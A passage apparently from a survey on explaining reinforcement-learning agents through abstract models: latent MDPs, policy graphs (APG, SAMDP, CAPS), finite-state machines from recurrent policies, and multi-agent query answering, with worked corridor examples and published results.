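Some researchers reject surrogate explanations when the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and recommends models that are interpretable from the start. The reasoning is that a surrogate is sometimes wrong about the original model unless the two always agree, in which case the surrogate could replace it. Running the distilled policy in place of the original agent partly follows Rudin's recommendation, but φ remains a black box.

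Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin's charge that such explanations "must be wrong" by pointing to the natural sciences. Scientists routinely use idealisations, which deliberately distort the truth, and they have not historically required explanations to be strictly accurate. A physics teacher who ignores friction can still explain why a ball rolls downhill. Sullivan therefore judges a distortion by whether it is harmless or deceptive.

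The three-state corridor model gives the correct average time to the goal for the agent that always goes right, so it is a harmless idealisation for someone planning around that average. It would mislead someone who needed to know the earliest possible arrival, because it allows a two-step journey that the agent cannot make.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also argues that approximations can give real understanding if their limits are clear. However, it mainly defends their use by scientists who want to learn about the world from a model. It distinguishes this from interpretability, which aims to explain the model's own behaviour factually and may require more accuracy. Explaining a trained agent is a form of interpretability, so the paper supports latent MDPs less than it might seem to.

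Another objection is that a surrogate may produce the same outputs in a completely different way, as it does here. Even if the distilled policy matched every action, it would choose by looking up a latent state, while the original computes its choice through layers of weights. A latent MDP can describe what the agent does and what tends to follow, but it doesn't reveal the network's internal computation.

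According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), most surrogate models in use lack rigorous assurances. Latent MDPs do have proven error bounds, but the bounds don't cover the original agent, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the published losses make them too loose to rule anything out.

### Decoding a latent state

The most direct way to interpret the model is to look at what each latent state represents. In the 2021 method, the state decoder outputs a normal distribution for each latent state, with a mean and a spread for every variable. Delgrange and colleagues offer this "for explainability". For example, the decoder might describe a CartPole latent state as a cart near the centre and a pole leaning about 3 degrees to the right, with a spread of 1 degree in the pole's angle.

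The mean can mislead when a latent state covers several different situations. The corridor's state A decodes to cell 1.5 with a spread of 0.5, but there is no cell 1.5. If φ merged poles leaning 5 degrees left with poles leaning 5 degrees right, the mean would be an upright pole, which belongs to neither group. A reader could suspect this from the spread of 5 degrees, but the 2023 decoder returns a single state without a spread. It is safer to look directly at some of the recorded states that φ maps to the latent state.

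Delgrange and colleagues mention decoding in one sentence and did not test whether the decoded states help anyone understand an agent.

### Event probabilities from value iteration

A model checker is a program that calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a property. In 2021, Delgrange and colleagues said that three existing model checkers, PRISM, Modest and Storm, could take their latent MDPs as input. In 2023 they wrote their own model checker because neural networks encode their latent states and transitions.

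Their program uses value iteration. For the event "C until T", it gives each latent state a number x(s̄):

- x(s̄) = 1 if s̄ is in T, because the event has happened.
- x(s̄) = 0 if s̄ is in neither C nor T, because the event can no longer happen.
- Otherwise, x(s̄) = γ Σ P̄_π̄(s̄′ | s̄) x(s̄′), the discounted average over the next latent states.

The computation starts with x = 0 everywhere outside T and applies the last rule repeatedly. The next table shows this computation for the event of reaching the goal in the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a latent policy that always goes right.

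| Round | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |

The true discounted probability from cell 1 is 0.63. After n rounds the error is at most γⁿ, so with γ = 0.99 about 690 rounds are enough to bring it below 0.001.

Delgrange and colleagues used this program to calculate how likely each distilled policy is to fail, with γ = 0.99. The table's last column converts their values into ordinary probabilities, assuming that every failure happens at step 100.

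| Task | What counts as failure | Discounted value | If failures happen at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | the cart or pole becomes unsafe before the episode ends | 0.032 | 8.7% |
| MountainCar | the episode ends before the car reaches its target | 0 | 0 |
| Acrobot | the episode ends before the arm reaches its target | 0.002 | 0.6% |
| LunarLander | the episode ends without a safe landing | 0.070 | 19% |
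| Pendulum | the episode ends with the pendulum outside the safe region | 0.035 | 9.5% |

The discounted values can be much lower than the failure rates because later failures count for less. A failure at step 100 counts as 0.37, and one at step 500 as 0.0066. If Acrobot's failures all came at the end of 500-step episodes, its value of 0.002 would mean that about a third of episodes failed. The paper does not report when the failures occurred, so one can't use these values to recover the failure rates or rank the agents by safety.

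The definition of failure for LunarLander is also ambiguous. The main text describes it as reaching an unsafe position or angle, while the appendix and the slides use the formula in the table. A lander that hovered safely until time ran out would count as a failure only under the formula.

MountainCar's value of zero supports the earlier guess that the target position in the 2023 list of labels is a misprint, because every episode would have failed if the target were beyond the end of the track.

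All five values describe the distilled policy inside the latent MDP. Delgrange and colleagues checked the latent MDP's predicted return against the original environment, but they do not report the same check for failures.

Value iteration calculates the failure probability x for every latent state, which can show where the agent becomes likely to fail. A reader could look for a transition from a state with a low failure probability to one with a high probability, then decode both states to see what changed. The single probability for the start of an episode doesn't explain why the agent fails, and this comparison would come closer.

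### Thousands of latent states

Even the smallest published model, with 512 latent states, is too large to draw. Its chain under the distilled policy could have 512 × 512 = 262,144 arrows, although many may have a probability close to zero.

Size is a problem for software too. A full transition table for the LunarLander model has 16,384 × 3 × 16,384 entries, or about 805 million. The 2021 version, with 65,536 latent states and five actions, would need about 27 times as many. Delgrange and colleagues chose the smaller model in 2023 so that verification would scale better.

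A precise question needs no drawing, because a model checker can answer it, but an overview requires grouping the latent states further.

### Actions the agent never takes

The corridor agent always goes right, so recordings of it contain no data on "left", and the local losses don't measure errors for that action. A latent MDP learned from these recordings therefore can't reliably predict what going left would do.

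Suppose two learned models agree on everything about "right", but "left" in B correctly leads back towards A in one model and straight to the goal in the other. Both give the same probability for every event under the agent's policy, but they predict opposite outcomes if the agent had turned left in B.

Planning with the second model would also give misleading results. With γ = 0.9, the discounted probability of reaching the goal from B would be 0.9 for going left and 0.80 for going right. A planner would therefore choose left, and the agent's choice to go right would look like a mistake.

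This flaw doesn't affect the failure values above, because value iteration under a fixed policy never uses the rows for actions the policy doesn't take. Delgrange and colleagues average their losses over the distilled policy's own behaviour because they aim to transfer results about that policy from the latent MDP to the original environment, not to answer counterfactual questions.

Answering them requires data on the missing actions. Starting the agent in random cells would not provide any, because it goes right from every cell. One could make it take a random action on, say, one step in ten, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous on a real robot. Recordings from training, when the agent was still trying different actions, are another possible source. In either case, the losses should be measured separately for each action, because rare actions would otherwise have almost no effect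 on the average.

### Failed distillation as a diagnosis

Sometimes the distilled policy performs much worse than the original. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that such a failure can be useful because it reveals that the original is not robust. An agent that performs well only when it knows its exact state will do badly when φ gives it only a rounded version of that state. In 2023 they reported that policies highly sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, took a lot of work to distil.

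But other causes are possible. The latent space may be too small, φ may have collapsed to a few states, or the settings may be poor. When Delgrange and colleagues searched for good settings, they found that the regulariser weights and the temperatures of the relaxed bits were important for performance. Some tasks may also require precise control, which would make any good agent hard to distil.

One can separate these causes by testing the original agent directly. If it also fails when its observations contain small random errors, about as large as the regions that φ merges, the agent is probably fragile. If it copes with these errors, the distillation is more likely the cause. Repeating the distillation with more latent states and different random seeds would help confirm this.

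### Published tests and other ways to verify a policy

The published tests of these latent MDPs concern verification and measure losses, returns and failure probabilities. There appears to be no study in which people used such a model to understand an agent, so it is unknown whether decoded states and event probabilities would improve people's predictions about one. Researchers have run user studies of other explanation methods. For example, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries with 20 people and answers to questions with 21.

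A latent MDP is one way to verify an agent, but other methods verify the original network directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether their results are certain or probabilistic, whether they cover one decision or many steps, and how strong their guarantees are. Most methods in its main table cover one decision. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier checks that no sensor reading within a given range of noise makes the network choose "forward".

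Such a check needs no distillation and no model of the environment, so its result applies to the original agent. But it can't establish that the robot never crashes. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as small errors build up.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues doesn't include the latent MDPs of Delgrange and colleagues. Its closest category is probabilistic verification over many steps, which includes methods that use labelled MDPs. Marzari and colleagues write that most methods in this area assume the environment's dynamics are known or accurately approximated, and that there are no standard benchmarks. A latent MDP addresses the first problem by learning the dynamics from recordings, but this introduces an approximation error that is hard to bound over many steps.

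The survey also describes methods that map where a network chooses unsafe actions. On CartPole, PREMAP found 75.5% of the unsafe region in 32 seconds without wrongly including any safe states, while ε-ProVe found 76.5% in two seconds with an error of 0.27%. These maps describe the original network directly, but they don't show how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe region.

The two approaches could be combined. A latent MDP could identify a latent state from which failure is likely, and its decoder could supply a typical range for each variable in that state. A verifier could then check what the original network does throughout those ranges. This would test whether the latent MDP describes the agent correctly where an error would matter most.

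## Graphs of abstract states as summaries of a policy

The published latent MDPs are too large to draw, but other researchers have set out to make graphs that can be drawn. They record a trained agent, sort the states it visits into a few groups, and draw an arrow for each move between groups. Most of these graphs are Markov chains, so they show where the agent goes under its own policy and leave out the actions it rejects.

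### Abstract policy graphs

Topin and Veloso introduced the abstract policy graph (APG) in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow has a probability. The algorithm needs the policy, its value function, a set of recorded steps and a list of yes-or-no features that describe each state. It works as follows:

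1. **Filter.** Discard every recorded step whose action differs from the one the policy would choose now. This makes it possible to reuse recordings from training.
2. **Group by action.** Put all states with the same action into one group.
3. **Score the features.** In each group, calculate how much each feature affects the value.
4. **Split.** Find the highest score in any group, and divide that group by that feature.
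5. **Repeat.** Continue until no score is above a threshold ε.
6. **Draw the arrows.** Count the moves between groups, as described earlier for latent transitions. Steps that end an episode lead to an extra "end" node.

The score of a feature f is

importance = |q₀ − q₁| × √(p₀p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the group's states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states.

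For the corridor agent that always goes right, step 2 puts all five states in one group. Suppose the features are "at the goal", "past halfway" (cells 3 and 4) and "even-numbered cell". With γ = 0.9, the scores are:

| Group | At the goal | Past halfway | Even-numbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five states | 0.219 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Cells 1–4 | – | 0.201 | 0.101 |
| Cells 1 and 2 | – | – | 0.089 |
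| Cells 3 and 4 | – | – | 0.112 |

Topin and Veloso suggest setting ε to the smallest gap between the action-values of the best and second-best actions. If we ignore the goal, where both actions have the same effect, the smallest gap in the corridor is 0.14, in cell 1. With this ε, the algorithm splits off the goal, divides the other cells at the halfway point, and stops, which gives the familiar grouping into A, B and G.

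The finished graph is a ring of three circles, A, B and G, each marked "right". Arrows lead from A to B and from B to G with probability 0.45 each, and from G back to A with probability 1. A and B also have arrows to themselves, with probability 0.55. Slips account for only 0.10 of this, and the other 0.45 is progress within the same circle, from cell 1 to cell 2 in A or from cell 3 to cell 4 in B. The graph also allows a two-step path from A to G, which the agent cannot actually take.

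An APG keeps the states of the latent MDP and one row of transition probabilities for each state. It has no rewards, although the value function guides the splits. It also has no labelling function, but the splits describe each node, such as "not at the goal and not past halfway" for A. These descriptions are readable only if the features mean something to a person.

The threshold ε allows larger differences in value than Topin and Veloso suggest when they interpret it as a limit on how much changing one feature would change the value on average. The score multiplies that change by √(p₀p₁), which is never more than ½, so the difference can be at least twice ε. Cells 1 and 2, for example, differ in value by 0.18 and still end up in the same group. The factor is even smaller for rare features. If a warning light is on in 1% of a group's states and lowers their value by 10, its score is just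 under 1. With ε = 1, the setting in the published experiments, the graph would not show the light.

The algorithm is fast. Each split fixes one feature, so each recorded step goes through at most |F| rounds of scoring, where |F| is the number of features. Each round scores up to |F| features, so the running time is at most proportional to |F|² times the number of recorded steps. For 15 features and 8,192 steps, that is about 1.8 million basic operations, up to a constant factor.

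The test domain, PrereqWorld, is a simplified factory in which the agent must make one particular item. In a four-item example, item 1 requires items 3 and 4, and making item 3 uses up an item 4, so the best plan is to make item 4, then 3, then 4 again, then 1. The state lists which items the agent has, and a setting controls how often ingredients are used up.

With 15 items, or 32,768 states, graphs built from 10% of the non-terminal states were right over 93% of the time about which features mattered, rising to 98.7% with 80% of the states. The graphs consistently predicted the agent's later actions correctly when outcomes were deterministic, but their predictions slowly became less accurate over longer horizons when outcomes were random. As the state space grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes in the graphs grew more slowly than the number of items.

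These conditions are favourable because the features are yes-or-no by design and match the task's structure, and because the policies came from value iteration, not neural networks. Topin and Veloso announced a user study but did not report one in the paper.

### Semi-aggregated MDPs

Each arrow in an APG stands for a single step, so the corridor graph needs loops. A semi-aggregated MDP (SAMDP) groups actions as well as states, so one arrow covers all the steps from one group to the next. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) applied this model to DQN agents that had learned to play the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. In an earlier version of the paper, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor had found the groups by eye. In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) called that process tedious and automated it.

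Zahavy and colleagues clustered the network's internal activations because similar screens can require different actions. In Seaquest, the player's submarine rescues divers. A few pixels show whether it is carrying one, which determines whether the player refills the submarine's air or loses a life by surfacing. They also give an example in which an agent fetches a ball and returns the same way. Clustering by position mixes the outward and return trips, and separating them requires a representation that depends on whether the agent has the ball.

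For each game, they recorded 120,000 states and the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in each state. The t-SNE method reduced the activations to two coordinates while keeping similar states close together, and the network's value estimate provided a third. They then clustered the points with a version of k-means that compares each cluster's centre with a state and its neighbours up to w steps before and after it in the recording, so consecutive states tend to stay together.

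A skill in this model is everything the agent does between entering one cluster and entering another. The model records each skill's average length k and average discounted reward r. In the corridor, the skill from A to B takes 2.22 steps on average, B to G takes 2.22, and G back to A takes one step and earns a reward of 1. All three arrows have probability 1, and there are no loops. The value of a cluster is then

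v = r + γᵏ × v(next cluster).

This gives values of 1.43 for A and 2.29 for the goal. The true values on entry are 1.44 and 2.30, while the latent MDP gave 1.53 and 2.37. Because the arrows have lengths, readers can't mistake them for a two-step journey to the goal, but the averages still don't show the difference between fast and slow laps.

The SAMDP therefore keeps states, rewards and a kind of action, called a skill. By definition, a skill always reaches its target, so the model attributes all uncertainty about the next cluster to the agent's choices. This is reasonable for Atari games, which were deterministic here, but if an agent fell on a slippery floor, the model would treat the fall as the agent's choice. Ben Zrihem and colleagues also say that their version models only the agent's own policy, so it contains no skills that the agent never used.

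To choose a model, Zahavy and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows of w = 1 to 7. They ranked the results by four measures:

- the error in the model's values
- the spread of states within each cluster
- how often the agent moves between clusters
- how unpredictable the next cluster is

They took the model that came near the top of all four rankings. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better. They also ignored moves shorter than two steps and moves with a probability below 10%. In the corridor, the first rule would delete the return from the goal to the start. The second could remove a rare mistake that ends the game, which a reader may want to find.

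The models' values were close to the average of the agent network's estimates in each cluster. In most clusters, games that more often followed the model's highest-rated moves tended to earn more reward.

Another test used separate transition probabilities from the best and worst of 100 recorded games. In 60 new games, the model raised an alarm once the agent's moves looked more like those of the worst games. In games without an alarm, the agent earned more than its average across all test games, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. But nobody took over from the agent after an alarm, so the test shows only that the model can recognise games that are going badly.

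The analysis also revealed some specific habits and weaknesses:

- **Breakout.** Once the agent starts digging a tunnel on the left, it stays in the same three clusters until the tunnel is finished. One cluster exists because of a bug that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. When few bricks remain, the agent can get stuck bouncing the ball along a fixed path.
- **Seaquest.** The agent sometimes shoots at the divers it should rescue. It never explores the bottom of the screen or collects more than two divers, and it scores about 5,000, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.
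- **Pacman.** The agent collects the four bonus bricks in a fixed order and sometimes hides from the ghosts in a corner.

People found much of this by colouring the map of states by hand-made features, such as the submarine's oxygen level. The automatically built graph for Breakout agreed with the hand-made clusters, but each node shows only an average screen image, which is blurred when its cluster contains several situations.

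### CAPS

CAPS, by McCalmon and colleagues, adds words to the nodes. The user first writes simple statements about the environment, such as "moving left quickly". CAPS then records fewer than 500 steps of the agent and clusters them with a decision tree. It adds artificial points spread evenly over the state space and trains the tree to separate the real states from them, so the branches enclose areas where real states are common. The data include the agent's action and value estimate, so these also influence the clusters.

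A taller tree gives more nodes. CAPS chooses the height that minimises

value error + average action entropy + α × number of nodes.

The entropy is low when the agent nearly always takes the same action within a node. α sets the penalty for a large graph. The value error compares each node's average value with the discounted average value of the nodes that follow. The published formula leaves out the immediate reward, so even an exact copy of the corridor would have an error of 1 at the goal.

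To name a node, CAPS keeps every statement that is true in more than a chosen share of the node's states. It joins two statements with "and" if they strongly correlate, and with "or" if they don't or if they can't both be true, such as "moving left" and "moving right". An older method kept only statements that were true in every state of a group, and it produced no description for one CartPole node. Because CAPS is more tolerant, its descriptions can be false for some states. In the corridor, "near goal" is true in half of B, so B's name would include it with a threshold of 40% but not 60%.

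CAPS also highlights nodes in which the agent is unusually sure of its action. In MountainCar, the engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill. The graph shows the car alternating between actions at the bottom until it gets high up the left slope. CAPS marks the node for that position as critical. There the agent usually stops accelerating, and the car rolls down and up the other side to the goal.

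The graph keeps the states, the probabilities of actions and moves, and approximate labels, but no rewards. To test its fidelity, McCalmon and colleagues counted how often the agent's action matched the graph's over about 2,000 steps. In five environments, CAPS matched or beat the APG and Zahavy's method, except in a small grid world where the APG could store the action for each state.

They also tested the graphs with people without special training. Each participant saw one frame of MountainCar and a graph, and had to pick the matching node. After learning the correct node, the participant had to say what the agent would do next.

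| Graph | Participants | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| APG | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy's method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The figures of 80% and 10% given earlier come from the 20 people in each group who spent longest on the task. CAPS has a large lead either way, but the other two graphs had no text. The APG algorithm records which features define each node, and printing them might have helped. The task tested whether people could find a node and read an action from it, which is easier than predicting a whole journey. Only 3% of people without a graph answered correctly, far below the third expected from random guessing among three actions, so most of them probably shared the same wrong intuition about the car.

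*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) added the expected number of steps left and the probability of failure to each node. In a study with students, who could also ask "what if" questions, 48% became more confident that they understood the MountainCar agent, and 18% became less confident. In a simpler grid world, the shares were 29% and 20%.

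### Finite-state machines from recurrent policies

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) turns agents with recurrent networks into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and observation.

One method first trains two autoencoders, one for the policy network's memory and one for its observations, that compress each list of numbers into a code made of −1s, 0s and 1s. It then inserts these autoencoders into the network, so that the memory and observations pass through the codes, and if necessary retrains the network to match the original's action probabilities. Running the modified network shows which codes occur and how they follow each other. A standard algorithm then merges states that always lead to the same actions.

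The states in this machine describe the agent's memory, whereas those in a latent MDP describe the environment. The machine has no rewards, labels or probabilities, because the environment determines the next observation. For the corridor agent, it would have a single state marked "right", so it wouldn't show that the agent runs laps.

Koul and colleagues tested the method on small tasks where they knew the correct machine. In one family of tasks, it recovered the smallest possible machine in 11 of 12 cases. They then applied it to six Atari games, with four sizes of code for each:

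| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The machines showed how each agent used its memory. In Pong, the next state depended only on the current observation, so the agent needed no memory. In Bowling, the machine had only one observation symbol, so the agent played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen. This is hard to notice by watching the agent play.

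The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the codes reproduced badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machine never pressed it.

A small machine can still be hard to understand. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that the coded observations and memory states are hard to interpret. Koul and colleagues had not yet tried to work out what these meant for the Atari games. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), Danesh, Koul and colleagues found that the merging step partly caused this difficulty. It combines any logically equivalent states, so frames that look completely different to a person can end up in one state.

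They therefore start from the unmerged machine and simplify only the drawing. For example, they replace a chain of states without branches with one long arrow and combine parallel arrows into one. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. For Bowling, this reduced 630 states to five decision points.

Next, they tested whether the decisions affected the score. They removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and forced the machine to take the most common branch instead. If the score hardly changed, they left the branch out. In all seven Atari games tested, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score.

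Pong had a single decision point in each round. The ball's starting position differed very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate sequence of moves for each. One sequence was enough for a perfect score, so the choice between them was either unnecessary or learned by accident. A map of the pixels that influenced the choice highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could be mistaken for a sign of strategy.

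A fixed sequence could work only because these versions of the games were deterministic. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to Atari games, different episodes used mostly different states and the machines were hard to analyse. In LunarLander, at least 184 decision points remained after pruning. The method worked best on CartPole, where two remained. The machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right, and later switches back.

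Pruning also changes the policy, so the final machine shows which observations are necessary for a good score, not what the original network does with them. Milani and colleagues similarly point out that, in this approach generally, the original agent acts like the extracted machine but does not work that way internally.

### A comparison of the methods

| Method | Grouping rule | Actions | Rewards | Labels | Fidelity test | Test with people |
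|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent MDP | learned φ that preserves labels | all latent actions | yes | yes | losses; return of the distilled policy | none found |
| APG | same action, then similar value | one per node | no | conditions on features | actions several steps ahead | 3% correct in the CAPS study |
| SAMDP | similar activations and value, close in time | observed moves between clusters | yes | no; average image | values; link between model's choices and reward | 16% correct in the CAPS study |
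| CAPS | decision tree on state, action and value | probabilities on the arrows | no | user's statements, with exceptions | share of matching actions | 70% correct |
| Moore machine, merged | same future actions | one per state | no | no | score in the game | none reported |
| Moore machine, unmerged | same memory code | one per state | no | no | score before and after pruning | none reported |

Unlike the graphs, the latent MDP has error bounds based on bisimulation and entries for actions that the agent doesn't take. The graphs are small enough to read, and the only direct comparison with people suggests that words on the nodes matter a great deal.

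Most of the fidelity tests check the agent's actions or score, so they barely test the graph's arrows. The corridor graph with A, B and G would match every action, even though it allows the impossible two-step journey. Comparing the graph's predicted travel times with recorded ones can test the arrows.

### Graphs of predicates and written summaries

Two of the graph methods in the recent survey by Saulières put states in the same node if the same predicates are true in them, rather than clustering them, so every description is exact. The number of nodes depends on the predicates the user supplies. With only the goal proposition, the corridor would have two nodes, and adding "past halfway" would give the three nodes A, B and G. The ten MountainCar statements in CAPS allow at most 25 combinations because they describe five positions and five velocities, but ten independent statements would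 allow 1,024. The 2026 method described earlier, which clusters states by their predicates and describes each cluster, is a compromise between exact descriptions and a small number of groups.

Another recent approach, SySLLM, replaces the graph with text. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), a program called a captioner turns each observation and action into a sentence, for example by listing where the objects are on a grid. A large language model then summarises the policy from the captions of many runs. Ben-Porat, Amir and colleagues presented the method in 2026. They argue that selected video clips show local behaviour and leave users to guess the agent's overall strategy.

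A written summary can describe a pattern that spans many nodes, such as how an agent explores, but it has no transition probabilities. Milani and colleagues warn about explanations that sound plausible without reflecting how the agent decides. A reader can check each arrow in a graph by counting recorded moves, but to check a sentence such as "the agent avoids risky areas", someone must first define which areas are risky.

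## Answers to users' questions about an agent

A graph of a whole policy contains far more than most users need at once. Someone who has just watched a robot drive past an obstacle wants to know why it did that. One can work out the answer from an abstract MDP, even if the MDP is too large to draw.

### A model of a team of robots

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) builds such a model for a team of agents under one joint policy. In its main example, a drone and two ground robots must rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground robot, removing the obstacle takes both ground robots, and any robot can fight the fire.

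The user first writes yes-or-no predicates. Here, six predicates record whether a robot detects each of the three tasks and whether it has completed each one. A joint abstract state lists all six values for all three robots, giving 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations. The trained team reached only 63 of them, connected by 577 transitions. The method estimates the transition probabilities by counting, as described earlier. The result resembles a latent MDP without rewards in which all the bits are labels and none are learned.

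Even 63 states are too many to read, so the method summarises the model by its most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. It gives each transition a length of −log(probability) and finds the shortest route. In the example, this path has eight states. A chart shows only the tasks completed along it:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | victim | – | fire |
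| Ground robot 1 | – | obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | victim | obstacle | – |

The most probable path may not show the most common order of tasks. Suppose the team rescues the victim first in 60% of runs, along ten different paths each taken in 6% of runs, and fights the fire first in the other 40%, always along the same path. The chart would show the team fighting the fire first, because that single path is the most probable.

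### One question, step by step

The same model can answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions. For "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the method works as follows:

1. **Select what is relevant.** Someone has already told the method that a rescue takes the drone and a ground robot. It therefore considers all three robots, the two predicates about the victim, and two joint actions: a rescue by the drone with ground robot 1, and one with ground robot 2.
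2. **Sort the states.** A state is a target if the team sometimes takes one of those joint actions there. All other states are non-targets.
3. **Write the states as bits.** Three robots with two predicates each give six bits, instead of 18.
4. **Find a short formula.** The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify logical formulas, looks for the shortest one that is true in every target and false in every non-target.
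5. **Translate it.** A template turns the formula into a sentence.

As an example of step 4, suppose the targets are 110, 101 and 111, where the digits show whether the drone, ground robot 1 and ground robot 2, in that order, detect the victim. The algorithm merges 110 and 111, which differ only in the third digit, into "the drone and ground robot 1 detect the victim". It also merges 101 and 111, which differ only in the second, into "the drone and ground robot 2 detect the victim". The answer is that the drone rescues the victim when the drone and ground robot 1 detect the victim, or when the drone and ground robot 2 do. One of the paper's sample answers has this form.

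Without the selection in step 1, the method's answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 fails to detect the fire, the obstacle, or both. This fits the recordings but includes two irrelevant tasks and leaves out the need for a partner. The unfiltered method is also slow. With four robots, it had not finished after an hour, while the filtered method took 31 milliseconds.

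However, the better answer obtained with the filter mentions cooperation partly because a person supplied that fact, so it is weaker evidence of what the team has learned than it seems.

For a "why not" question, the state the user asks about becomes the target, and the states where the robots do take the action become the non-targets. The answer is the shortest description of how the target differs from the non-targets. In one example from Boggess and colleagues, the answer is that two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither detects it. This difference between situations may not be the cause of the robots' behavior. The method also needs examples of the action, so it couldn't explain why the corridor agent never goes left.

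The answer to a "what" question is the relevant action that the agent takes most often. For example, the drone "is most likely to rescue the victim when it detects the victim". But if "move" isn't on the list of relevant actions, the answer would be the same even for a drone that nearly always moved away.

### Questions about the order of tasks

Users may also want to know why the team didn't follow a different plan. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) add an initial state and a labelling function to the model, so that a model checker can test whether a sequence of tasks is possible. In one example, the user asks why the robots don't follow a plan in which robots I and II remove the obstacle, then robot I rescues the victim, and then robots II and III fight the fire.

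The model checker finds no path that fits the plan. The method finds the first task that fails, explains why, repairs the plan as little as possible and checks again. Here it explains that the robots must fight the fire before they can remove the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. The repaired plan is possible, so the method stops.

A "no" from the model checker may be wrong, because the team may be able to do things that the recordings don't contain. The method therefore restarts the team from recorded states that already match part of the plan, favouring those with few samples, and adds the new runs to the model. In the experiments it made ten extra runs. If the missing behaviour occurs in 1% of such runs, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten will contain it.

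A "yes" can be wrong, although Boggess and colleagues argue that it is always correct because every transition in the model comes from a real step. Suppose a robot has enough battery left for task 4 after doing tasks 1, 2 and 3 in that order, but the order 2, 1, 3 drains the battery. If no predicate records the battery, both orders can end in the same abstract state. The model then contains the path 2, 1, 3, 4, which the robot can never complete. The corridor's two-step journey from A to G has the same fault.

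The order of two tasks can be unknown when each robot has its own policy and the robots share no clock. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* expresses this uncertainty in its answers with wording such as "task B *may* need to be completed". Answers based on a latent MDP could use similar wording where the transition probabilities are estimated from little data.

### Changing the environment until the agent behaves as expected

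The methods so far search recordings of the agent for an answer. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead ask how the environment would have to differ for the agent to do what the user expected.

In one example, a taxi drives to a fuel station before it picks up its passenger, but the user expected it to go straight to the passenger. The method first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still goes to the fuel station. The method then removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi, which now goes straight to the passenger. The explanation is that the taxi needs fuel, which the user presumably didn't know.

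The changes, called transforms, come from research on faster planning. The experiments used five kinds:

- ignoring part of the state, which merges states
- keeping only the likely outcome of an action
- letting the agent choose among an action's possible outcomes
- dropping a condition for taking an action
- ignoring an action's effect when it makes a fact false

Merging states uses the same φ and weights w as the formulas for P̄ and R̄ above. Merging doesn't always remove a constraint completely. If the model leaves out the fuel gauge, it averages over full and empty tanks, so the taxi moves with some probability between 0 and 1.

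A transform can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by an icy route of two steps, with a 20% chance at each step of a fall that ends the episode, or by a dry route of four steps. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted to γᵗ after t steps, the icy route is worth 0.8² × 0.9² = 0.52 and the dry one 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so the agent takes the dry route. If a transform keeps only the most likely outcome of each step, the agent never falls, the icy route is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and the agent takes it instead. A user who expected the agent to take the short route can then see that it avoids that route because of the risk of falling.

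The search starts from the original MDP and adds one transform at a time, trying the smallest total changes first. After each addition, it trains the agent and checks whether

ψ(π̃(s)) = π′(φ(s))

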